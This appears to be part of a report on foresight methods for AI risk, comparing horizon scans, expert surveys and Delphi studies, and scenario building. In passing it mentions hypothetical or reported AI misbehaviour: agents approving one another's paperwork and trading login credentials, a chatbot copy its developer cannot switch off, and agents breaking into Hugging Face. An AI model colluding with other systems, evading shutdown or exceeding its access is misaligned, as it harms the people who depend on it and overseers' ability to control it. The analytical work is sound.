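| AI customs agents approving one another's paperwork | 300 (5) | 200 (5) | 500 (5) | 500 (4) | 4.75 |

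Chen's scores span only 60 points and Amina's span 600, so averaging the raw scores would give her preferences about ten times as much weight as his. Using ranks instead gives the experts equal weight, but it doesn't show how strongly each expert preferred one issue to another.

The biological engineering scans use Z-scores, which keep that information. The organisers subtract the expert's average from each score and divide the result by the expert's standard deviation, a measure of how widely that expert's scores vary. Amina's 900 for credential trading becomes (900 − 620) / 214, or about 1.3. Chen's 560 for the scams becomes (560 − 536) / 20.6, or about 1.2. The two experts' favourites have similar Z-scores, even though their raw scores were 340 points apart.

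Sutherland's group has replaced the mean with the median to reduce bias, since one unusual scorer can shift a mean substantially. In the example, Dara's fifth place for the scams puts them behind credential trading on the mean, but the two issues would tie with medians of 2.5.

The organisers keep four issues and drop the customs agents. Amina looks into the chatbot and finds hospitals in three countries still running copies that the developer cannot switch off. Bruno reports that researchers have studied fake election videos for years and that all four experts had heard of them. Chen can trace the credential trading only to a single log file. Dara, who had put the scams last, finds police in two countries describing the same script. After discussing these findings, the experts score the issues again.

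| Second scoring | Amina | Bruno | Chen | Dara | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn chatbot | 850 (2) | 750 (1) | 580 (2) | 900 (1) | 1.5 |
| Mobile-money scams | 700 (3) | 700 (2) | 590 (1) | 650 (2) | 2.0 |
| Credential trading | 900 (1) | 500 (3) | 570 (3) | 600 (3) | 2.5 |
| Fake election videos | 200 (4) | 150 (4) | 480 (4) | 300 (4) | 4.0 |

The chatbot and the scams make the final list, although neither was in the top two before. Amina still ranks credential trading first, and nobody has to change her mind.

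The customs agents issue shows a weakness in the procedure. The experts dropped it when they knew least about it, so they never found out whether there was evidence for it. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues partly addressed this by letting participants rescue issues that were about to be dropped, which saved two.

### What became of the first 15 issues

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, reviewed what had become of the 15 issues from the 2009 scan. Five had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data.

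They based these judgements on a short review of each issue, the number of scientific and news articles mentioning it before and after 2009, and a Delphi-style scoring of how its importance had changed. Combining these methods is sensible because each has faults. Article counts measure attention more than effects, and they tend to rise for most subjects as the scientific literature grows. The scoring depends on opinion, and the organisers were assessing their own scan. Sutherland and Ockendon conclude that "almost all" of the issues increased in importance, which is generous given that four of the 15 had little or no effect.

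Even so, 11 out of 15 is a good result for issues that few people knew about at the time. In 2010, researchers asked 12 conservation organisations whether they had heard of the listed issues. More than half had not heard of synthetic meat, and 77% (nine or ten organisations) had not heard of microplastics. The sample was small, but these were the organisations one would most expect to know about microplastics.

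The figure of 11 out of 15 does not measure how many important issues the scan missed, which matters more to a government that wants to avoid surprises. Measuring that would require a list of every little-known issue that became important for conservation between 2009 and 2019. If there were 22, the panel caught half of them, and if there were 110, it caught a tenth, but the review would have produced the same result in both cases. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland acknowledge that missed issues still need study.

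The review also had no comparison group. The 2009 panel rejected many issues before settling on 15, and following up the rejected ones would show whether the scoring had picked the right issues. If the rejected issues had done equally well, the credit would belong to the people who proposed issues, and the two rounds of scoring would have added little. Researchers could run this test on the 2020 biological engineering scan, because Kemp and colleagues published the full score sheets.

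Listing an issue that never emerges is also not always an error. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening can be worth listing, even though nine out of ten such disasters will not happen. A scan whose listed issues all emerged would probably have left out too many unlikely but serious ones.

It is harder to tell whether the scans changed what anyone did. Sutherland and colleagues found that by 2018 the conservation organisations had become more aware of the issues, and that the share of them working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 issues and fallen for six. But microplastics would surely have become well known without the scan. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council, which helps fund the scans, has used them in its strategic planning. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland say that nobody has yet tested how well horizon scans inform policy, and that direct influence is difficult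 to trace because officials combine many sources without naming them.

### Two scans of biological engineering

Biological engineering resembles AI in ways that conservation does not. Companies and armed forces fund much of the research, the same technique can be used to cure people or to kill them, and a product released in one country can spread to others. Wintle and colleagues published the first horizon scan of the field in 2017, and Kemp and colleagues repeated it with a larger and more international panel.

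| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and the US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues submitted, after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Publication | November 2017 | May 2020 |

Several issues on the two lists would qualify as transnational risks. Gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, could cross a border with the insects that carry them. "Cloud labs" run experiments for remote customers, who could easily be in another country, and lab staff may never ask what an experiment is for. The 2020 panel also warned that police use of new brain-altering chemicals could gradually undermine the Chemical Weapons Convention.

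Kemp and colleagues describe later developments in four of the 20 issues from 2017. One is human genome editing, which made headlines when the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. Another is vaccine platforms, which developers can adapt from one disease to another. The 2017 panel expected these to be most relevant in more than ten years, but developers were using them against COVID-19 less than three years later. The panel had picked an important technology but badly misjudged when it would matter, so a government that planned by the list's dates would have started too late. Four examples also can't show how accurate the list was overall. That would take a systematic check of all 20 issues, which Kemp and colleagues suggest for future scans.

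#### Did the discussion improve the list?

In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, so some of the change must have come from having different voters.

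Within the shortlist, the first-round scores were practically useless for predicting which issues would survive discussion. Of the 41 shortlisted issues, 21 came from outside the first-round top 20. A random selection of the final 20 would have included about ten of those 21 on average, and the actual selection included 11. Yet the organisers had used the same scores to remove about half of the original list. The scores may still be good enough to separate hopeless issues from promising ones, but it seems likely that some good issues were removed too.

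Kemp and colleagues also tried using devil's advocates. They assigned two participants to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop and secretly asked two others to propose more speculative issues. Four of the nine issues proposed by the second pair reached the final list, compared with 20 of all 83 submissions, or about one in four. Using devil's advocates takes little effort and is probably worth copying, though a sample of two people cannot show whether the role helped or they were simply good at spotting issues.

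On average, 68% of participants had already heard of the speculative proposals, only slightly below the 70% for all issues. Kemp and colleagues note that the figure falls to 61% without the two best-known proposals, but almost any result would look better without its worst cases. The average for the final list was 69%. That is high for supposedly novel issues, although ministers may still be unaware of subjects that most specialists know.

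#### How much depends on the panel

The two lists differ substantially. Kemp and colleagues give three likely reasons: they defined the field more broadly, half of their participants were new, and both the research and the world had changed. Nobody can separate these effects after the fact. Two panels would have to scan the same field at the same time to show how much a list depends on who is on the panel.

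Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence across ten years of conservation scans that the topics listed reflected the participants' expertise, perhaps because each panel member also consults many other people. But a panel can still share blind spots unrelated to its members' specialities. Most respondents in the 2020 scan came from rich countries, and the panel under-represented industry, affected communities and policymakers. For AI, a shortage of people from industry would be a serious flaw, because developers hold much of the unpublished evidence. Sutherland and Ockendon have also struggled to find participants who know the wide range of new technologies.

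### Scans of AI risks

A limited search found no scan of this design devoted to AI risks in 2025 or 2026. One may well exist, for example as an unreleased government scan. Such scans can also be hard to recognise because horizon scanning has no standard reporting rules, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) points out for new health technologies. AI does appear in scans of other fields. The 15 issues in the 2026 conservation scan include new AI tools, according to BES-Net, a network on biodiversity and ecosystem services.

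The closest equivalent for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts. Large surveys in which experts rate a fixed list of risks differ from horizon scans because they can't identify risks missing from the list. *Trouble on the horizon*, which covers invasive species, similarly does not count surveys of priority issues as horizon scanning.

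Sutherland's procedure will have to be much faster if it is adapted to AI. Wintle and colleagues published their list a year after the workshop, and Kemp and colleagues took more than seven months. Those delays matter little for engineered crops, which need years of field trials, but an AI list published after a year would describe systems that most users had already replaced. Most of the delay comes after the second scoring, when the list already exists. An AI panel could give governments a short version within days and publish the full article later.

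## Expert surveys and Delphi studies of AI risks

A survey can collect the views of several hundred experts in two weeks, while the biological engineering scans took months just to be published. Asking experts to rate a fixed list of risks is a poor way to find new ones, but it can show how worried they are and how much they agree.

### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

*Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) includes the results of the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, an expert survey it describes as a horizon-scanning exercise. The Advisory Body was the temporary group that proposed the UN Scientific Panel. UN staff ran the survey from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. The organisers started with people in their own networks and the Advisory Body's, followed up recommendations from early respondents, and kept inviting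 people from regions that discussions of AI often leave out. This worked reasonably well, as half of the respondents came from outside the UN's group of Western countries, including 67 from Africa.

Respondents rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, both overall and for each of 14 listed harms. For harms overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. This figure doesn't translate into a probability of harm, because an expert who saw a small chance of disaster and another who was certain of a modest rise in fraud could both have ticked "concerned".

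Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, worried the most respondents (78%), followed by the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%), inequality arising from unequal control of the technology (74%) and malicious use by criminals or terrorists (72%). Twelve of the 14 harms worried a majority. The exceptions were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (about 42%) and unintended interactions among AI systems, such as trading programs that collude (about 38%).

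Ratings varied noticeably with respondents' region and gender. African respondents were the most concerned overall, averaging 4.26 out of 5, and those from Asia and the Pacific were the least, averaging 3.79. Respondents from outside the Western group rated 12 of the 14 harms higher than Western respondents did. The gap was widest for inaccurate information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, and almost as wide for unintended autonomous actions. Women were more concerned than men about every harm. Men ranked armed conflict first and human rights violations eighth, while women ranked information integrity first and human rights violations fifth. Experience of building AI systems made much less difference, with an overall average of 3.95 among respondents who had it and 4.00 among the rest.

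### What a fixed list misses

The survey depended on a list of AI risks, even though the Advisory Body itself called a complete and permanent list "a fool's errand". Suppose one respondent knew that AI agents had begun trading login credentials. This person could have given a 5 to the closest item, "unintended multi-agent interactions", but readers of the results would not have learned why.

Averaging responses makes the problem worse. Little-known issues score higher in Sutherland's conservation scans, but they score lower in a survey of concern because most respondents have no reason to worry about something they haven't heard of. An item near the bottom of the list may therefore be unimportant or just too new to be widely known, and readers can't tell which from the average.

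The organisers partly made up for this with open questions. One asked which emerging trends could have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risks over the next 18 months. Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six mentioned agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The published percentages suggest that this was between 9 and 16 people out of 348. The trend they noticed was important, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that was eight months after the survey's 18-month window closed.

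Respondents also said who they thought was most likely to be harmed. Most answers were predictable, and marginalised communities, the global South and children featured prominently. But the answers also included people who treat AI as a companion, a group that none of the 14 listed harms fits well. Written answers like these are more useful for a horizon scan than the averages for the 14 harms, and a team with little time should read the rare ones first.

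### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts for probabilities instead of levels of concern. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts read one another's anonymous comments between rounds, and 214 completed all three. The team pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, but this made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option, and a Delphi study depends on experts reconsidering their answers.

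The experts judged 24 risks from an existing classification, which MIT researchers had built from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it could cause in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

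A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

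| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
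| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

The order of the risks is not very informative, because the intervals overlap heavily and the average severity of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The order also depends on the measure used. False information was in the top five for average severity, but misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe. A government that mainly fears the worst case would therefore rank the risks differently from one that wants to reduce total harm.

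The experts also considered users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues broke these answers down by type of organisation and by economic sector but not by country, so the results do not show which risks are transnational, though some clearly are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the world may still be at risk if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities but others do not. An AI race is also transnational, because a state that slows its own developers has no power over those in other countries.

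### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

A 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks is an alarming result. How alarming depends largely on what the experts were picturing.

The definition is very broad. Setting a million deaths equal to $100 billion values a life at $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries generally assume. At the upper end, Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

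Even the higher threshold may not require a disaster in the ordinary sense, since losses of $20 billion a year would meet it if experts added them up over five years. One anonymous participant argued that it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. The combined harm from thousands of separate hiring and lending tools could then count as a "catastrophe", although each national regulator might have dealt with the tools in its own country. That harm would be serious, but a government's preparations for it would have almost nothing in common with those for a pandemic.

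The published figures are also means, not medians. Suppose eight experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 80%. The mean is 20%, but no expert gave an estimate close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the most extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Readers would learn more from how many experts gave each answer than from any average.

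The probabilities of the risks also can't be added together, because the risks are not independent. A pathogen designed with AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and an AI race is mainly a cause of other risks on the list. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the surveyed risks overlapped completely, the chance would be only that of the likeliest risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers against inferring a high one.

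#### Who answered

The team approached 826 people by direct invitation or through colleagues' recommendations, and could trace 163 participants to those approaches. That suggests about 109 others, or 40% of the panel, came through a public self-nomination form or targeted outreach. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. Volunteers also needed experience or publications in the field to qualify, and someone who thinks AI risks are exaggerated is less likely to have spent years working on them.

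Most experts rated only risks in their own specialities, which might raise the figures further, though the evidence for this is mixed. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but specialists' severity ratings placed it only 20th. Specialists seem to have been less alarmed by this risk than the experts as a whole.

The panel was also much more Western than the Pulse Check's. Of the 211 people who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Only nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. Some individual results are based on responses from few people. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, but only 34 participants claimed expertise in it.

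#### Tolerable and intolerable risks

MIT's Sloan School of Management described the catastrophic risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many frameworks. The two frameworks they cite come from American dam safety, where engineers can inspect the structure and study previous failures. Applying the same threshold to an average of opinions is questionable, and the researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

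The result still deserves attention. Even if the experts exaggerated every probability tenfold, dangerous capabilities would have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and most governments would not accept that level of risk from a dam. The study gives a good reason to investigate the highest-rated risks, but a much weaker reason to spend twice as much on a risk rated at 20% as on one rated at 10%.

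The effect of mitigation is harder to interpret because the second scenario's description was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another a voluntary code. The fall from about 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks suggests the experts thought action would help, but it doesn't show which action they had in mind.

### When forecasts can be scored

Nobody will be able to check most of these probabilities in 2030. A million deaths would be obvious, but people could argue for years over whether a "global breakdown of truth and trust" had taken place. If governments adopt new safeguards, the business-as-usual estimates can't be checked either, because they assume no such safeguards.

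Forecasting researchers avoid this by asking about events that either clearly happen or don't. They usually score each forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives each of 24 possible disasters a 20% chance and another gives each a 2% chance. If none occurs, the first expert averages 0.04 and the second 0.0004. If three occur, the first averages 0.115 and the second 0.120, so the more worried expert scores slightly better. When disasters are this rare, one or two more or fewer can change which expert scores better.

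The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on more ordinary questions. Saeri and colleagues cite its finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They accept that their own experts may be less well calibrated than superforecasters, but they chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

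Tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, at least 60 times lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the two sets of estimates refer to different events, so both could be roughly right. A catastrophe in the tournament could require 800 million deaths instead of one million, and financial losses alone did not qualify. Saeri and colleagues also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for an estimate of 20% means anywhere from 2% to 100%.

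A good record on ordinary forecasting questions does not prove that someone can judge rare disasters. Superforecasters may have learned that dramatic events seldom happen, a rule that works well until a new technology changes how often they do. Specialists may notice that change earlier, or they may be too invested in the subject to judge it well. A forecasting tournament can measure how much the two groups disagree long before anyone can determine which is right.

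A survey of AI risks could include a few questions that will be settled soon. In late 2025, the organisers could have asked whether an AI agent would break into an outside company's systems during a test before August 2026. They would now know who had expected it, and could check whether those people also gave higher probabilities to distant catastrophes. The Pulse Check came fairly close to this when 89% of its respondents predicted that AI adoption would speed up over the next 18 months, and 74% predicted that technical progress would. But the organisers never specified how to measure either, so the predictions are hard to check.

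### Looking for disagreement

A Policy Delphi is meant for the many policy questions that will never have a correct answer to score experts' responses against. Its organisers aim to map the arguments and find out where experts differ, without pushing the group towards agreement.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study the future of AI governance in Europe. The researchers invited 203 experts in 2024. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The researchers let new participants join in the second round to widen the range of views, and they reported the earlier results only in general terms. This makes sense if the aim is to collect arguments, but the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the other side.

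Participants rated the likelihood and desirability of various developments separately. They rated greater citizen participation in AI governance as desirable but unlikely. A single "importance" score would have hidden this difference, which is the most useful part of the answer because a government that favours the idea can see that experts don't expect it to happen by itself.

Although the study was about disagreement, one of its main findings was that participants broadly agreed on one point: whether European AI law lasts will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or original scope. This agreement may partly reflect the makeup of the panel, which included no more than two people from industry in either round. Ojanen and colleagues published the study in December 2025, about a year and a half after the fieldwork. By then, the European Commission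 had proposed loosening some of its digital rules, so part of the debate had moved on.

Horizon scanning can use the spread of expert ratings as well as the average. Ten experts who split evenly between ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as ten who all choose 3, so ranking risks by average hides the difference. The split deserves more attention, because half of the panel may know something that the other half doesn't. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, which is largely factual and could be reduced by research, from disagreement about who is responsible, which is largely a matter of values. A scanning team should follow up the factual disagreements and pass the others on to politicians.

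### Why the 2024 and 2026 rankings differ

The behaviour of AI systems themselves appears to have moved from the bottom of experts' concerns to the top between the Pulse Check and the publication of the Delphi study in June 2026.

| Rank | Pulse Check, May 2024: share concerned or very concerned | Delphi study, late 2025: average severity out of 5 | Delphi study, late 2025: share choosing the risk among their top three |
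|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage to information integrity (78%) | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | State use of AI in armed conflict (75%) | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Centralisation of power (23.5%) |
| 3 | Inequality from unequal control of AI (74%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Malicious use by non-state actors (72%) | Centralisation of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) |
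| 5 | Discrimination (67%) | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Weapons, concentrated power and bad information appear in all three columns under various names, so experts' concerns changed less than the top-ranked risks suggest. The main change is in how experts rated risks from AI systems acting on their own. In 2024, unintended autonomous actions ranked 13th of 14. In late 2025, experts ranked dangerous capabilities first and gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

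The most natural explanation is that AI agents became much more capable between the two surveys. Even in May 2024, half of the Pulse Check's respondents had become more concerned over the previous three months, and almost none had become less concerned. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) linked the study to the Hugging Face breach when it reported the results that July, but the experts had finished answering eight months earlier, so the breach cannot have influenced them.

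Wording explains part of the difference. The Pulse Check asked which harms would get worse within 18 months, a question that favours problems that already exist. The Delphi study asked for the chance of extreme harm within five years, which favours new and powerful technology. The listed items also differ. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deliberate misuse by criminals, which "unintended autonomous actions" excludes.

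The last column of the table gives a rough test of how the question affects the ranking. For this column, the Delphi panel chose their top three concerns, which is closer to what was asked in 2024. Dangerous capabilities ranked first for severity but tied for fourth as a top concern, and two of the five leading concerns were about information. The ranking thus moved halfway back towards that of 2024, although the date was the same. The comparison is imperfect because all 272 experts chose top concerns but only specialists rated severity.

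The sample also changed, but the differences in nationality and gender should have made the risk look smaller in 2025. The Delphi panel was more Western and had proportionally fewer women (26%, against 45% in the Pulse Check). In 2024, Western respondents and men were less worried than others about unintended autonomous actions, and weighting that year's answers to match the Delphi panel's regional mix would lower the average for that item by about 0.1 points. Professional background is a more plausible cause of the increase. The UN drew on people it had consulted about subjects from agriculture to children's rights, while 125 of the 272 Delphi participants claimed expertise in AI misalignment.

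The European study ran at around the same time as the Pulse Check, with different participants. When Ojanen and colleagues asked about risks to democratic societies, the top answers were concentration of power (55%) and disinformation (46%), and several participants said they worried more about near-term harms than about existential ones. These results are only weak evidence that expert opinion really was different in mid-2024, because a question about democracy is likely to produce answers about power and disinformation.

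Wording probably explains a good part of the shift, and greater worry about AI agents much of the rest, but nobody can calculate the shares because the surveys changed the question, the list and the respondents at the same time. Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking expert judgement over time. The simplest way would be to ask the same people a few identical questions every year and let them add anything they think is missing from the list.

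## Scenario building

Scenario builders write several internally consistent accounts of the future and compare what people would have to do to respond in each. They use these accounts to explore how harm from AI agents, for example, would start, which countries it would reach first and what governments could still do by then. A survey can show that experts worry about AI agents, but not how such events would unfold.

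### From drivers to stories

Suppose a health ministry's foresight team is studying how attacks on hospital networks by AI agents hosted abroad might develop by 2030. The team starts by listing drivers, the forces that could make the problem better or worse. These might include the pace of AI progress, governments' willingness to shut down attacking servers at one another's request, the number of hospital machines online, and public attitudes to AI.

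Next, the team rates each driver for importance and uncertainty. The number of machines online is very important, but it will almost certainly rise, so every scenario includes that rise as background. Public attitudes are hard to predict but would make little difference to an attack. The pace of progress and international cooperation are both important and uncertain, so the team builds its scenarios around these two "critical uncertainties".

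The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) made a similar distinction. It said that leading models would almost certainly become more capable over the next few years, as long as developers had enough data, computing power, money and skills, but that it was uncertain which capabilities would come and when.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, filtered its drivers differently. It began with 25 that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This filtering saves work, since two drivers that always move together add no new scenarios, but it can also remove a driver that matters to a particular reader, as job losses would to a labour ministry.

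The think tank then treated each of the nine drivers as a yes-or-no question, for example whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. It listed all 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers and removed the unsuitable ones, a method called morphological analysis. One rule removed every combination with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not race so hard without it. Together, the four published rules leave 210 combinations. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, so the selection depended heavily on judgement.

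A rule that seems purely logical can also contain an assumption. Unless there was an international agreement, the think tank ruled out scenarios that combined a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors, with an American lead over China of less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. If it is Chinese, both can be true, because an American developer that trails also counts as less than a year ahead. As written, the rule removes every scenario in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year without an agreement.

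Under another rule, the think tank excluded scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered such a future plausible but less relevant to policy. That's a reasonable editorial choice, but the exclusion isn't evidence that large-scale misuse would occur.

Once the team has its combinations, it writes the accounts. The think tank wrote its scenarios year by year, and some begin the same way but diverge after a single event. The two versions of its "Plateau" scenario, for example, diverge after a huge training run in 2027, which disappoints in one version and succeeds in the other. This gives readers a specific event to watch for.

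In the last step, the team names observable signs for each scenario. These are events that would have to happen early if the scenario were true and would be unlikely in the others.

### A two-by-two example

The hospital team has two critical uncertainties, growth in AI capabilities and cooperation between countries, which give four combinations. It needs to define both before writing the scenarios. Growth counts as fast if the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles at least once a year. The UN Scientific Panel cites doublings every four to seven months, so progress could slow noticeably and still count as fast. Cooperation counts as strong if the countries that host most of the world's data centres shut down attacking servers within a day of a foreign request.

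| | Strong cooperation | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | *Joint defence.* Attacks are ingenious but short, because host countries cut them off within hours. Attackers move to countries outside the arrangement. **Signs:** (1) a growing share of attacks comes from countries that have not joined; (2) governments let a joint centre cut off servers before a national official approves. | *Every hospital for itself.* Rich hospitals buy AI defences, and poor ones unplug equipment. **Signs:** (1) insurers stop covering hospitals against attacks by AI agents; (2) governments block internet traffic from whole countries. |
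| **Slow growth** | *Police work.* Defenders catch up, and investigators trace most attackers. **Signs:** (1) nearly all successful attacks use methods already known; (2) courts convict people of attacks on foreign hospitals, with evidence from the host country. | *A chronic nuisance.* Criminals with little skill reuse old tools from the same few safe havens. **Signs:** (1) servers that victims reported are still attacking three months later; (2) criminals sell the same attack tools for over a year without updating them. |

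Insurers withdraw in the scenario that combines fast growth with weak cooperation, because attacks change too quickly for them to estimate their losses and no host country stops the attacks. With slow growth, insurers would have time to adjust their prices, and with strong cooperation the losses would be smaller. The total number of attacks would be a poor indicator of which scenario is unfolding, because it could rise in all four, at least for a while.

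A little arithmetic shows how much a good sign is worth. Suppose the team starts by giving each scenario a 25% chance. It thinks insurers would withdraw with 60% probability under "every hospital for itself" and 20% under each of the others. If insurers do withdraw, the probability of that scenario rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.2), or 50%. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise it to 75%. One sign alone leaves an even chance that the team is looking at the wrong scenario, which is why it needs at least two for each. (The calculation assumes that one of the four scenarios must come true, which no careful scenario builder would claim.)

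The two axes also affect each other. Rapid progress can frighten governments into cooperating, as when the Hugging Face breach helped bring about the Bridgetown summit, or it can convince them that their lead is too valuable to share. The team should therefore describe how the world might move from one cell to another. It should also remember what the grid leaves out, such as whether the attackers use open-weight models that no developer can withdraw. Morphological analysis can handle more drivers, but readers would find it much harder to see why the team chose a particular scenario.

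### Scenarios to 2030

The UK government published its scenarios just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the Centre for Future Generations published its own in July 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office.

| | UK government | Centre for Future Generations | Cass-Beggs and da Mota (CIGI) |
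|---|---|---|---|
| When the work took place | April to September 2023 | August 2024 to April 2025 | One day, 26 March 2025 |
| Critical uncertainties | Capability; ownership and access; safety; level of use; geopolitics | Nine yes-or-no drivers, presented to readers as two: pace of progress and concentration of developers | Capability; controllability; number of leading developers |
| Method | Workshops and morphological analysis | Morphological analysis, then several rounds of expert feedback | 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five scenarios for discussion |
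| Participants | Over 30 experts from industry and academia, plus government departments | The think tank's staff and 20 outside experts, none with direct industry ties | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives |
| Time horizon | 2030 | About 2030, with some stories running to 2032 | 2030 |
| Result | Five scenarios, all of them difficult | Five scenarios with two endings each | Five scenarios, three of them with superintelligence |
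| Main message | Policies should hold up under very different conditions | Even existing AI will change society, so "business as usual" is unlikely | Governments should prepare for the most extreme scenarios now |

The choice of scenarios shaped some of these messages. UK officials left out new government policies so that readers could test their own ideas against each future. They also excluded largely favourable futures, because most of their experts thought that managing the risks would require government action. Because of these choices, the five scenarios' bleakness is not evidence that the future will turn out badly.

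Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise chose mainly extreme scenarios, which they considered more challenging and more neglected. Their advice to prepare for extremes partly restates that choice. They also doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence (an AI that vastly exceeds human abilities), especially if it arrived by 2030. But they included scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a good use of the method, since it makes people work out where their own assumptions lead. In one such scenario, two rival powers might settle into a stable balance but face a higher risk of catastrophic war. In another, the worst outcome is a global tyranny.

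Some of the workshop's findings are useful even to readers who think superintelligence is far off. The group discussing a single American superintelligence concluded that believing a rival had built one could be enough to provoke a first strike, which means a false rumour could cause a war. Another group discussed a future in which AI has barely improved by 2030, and decided that wider adoption alone would transform national security.

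The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) similarly concludes that even widespread use of current systems could change the nature of work. But the two exercises are not fully independent, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the think tank's 20 experts. So were Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later co-wrote the OECD's scenario paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (February 2026). Cass-Beggs also used to run the OECD's foresight work. The people who write AI scenarios for governments evidently know one another well, which helps them learn from each other's mistakes but also means they may make some of the same ones.

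### Scenarios in the assessment reports

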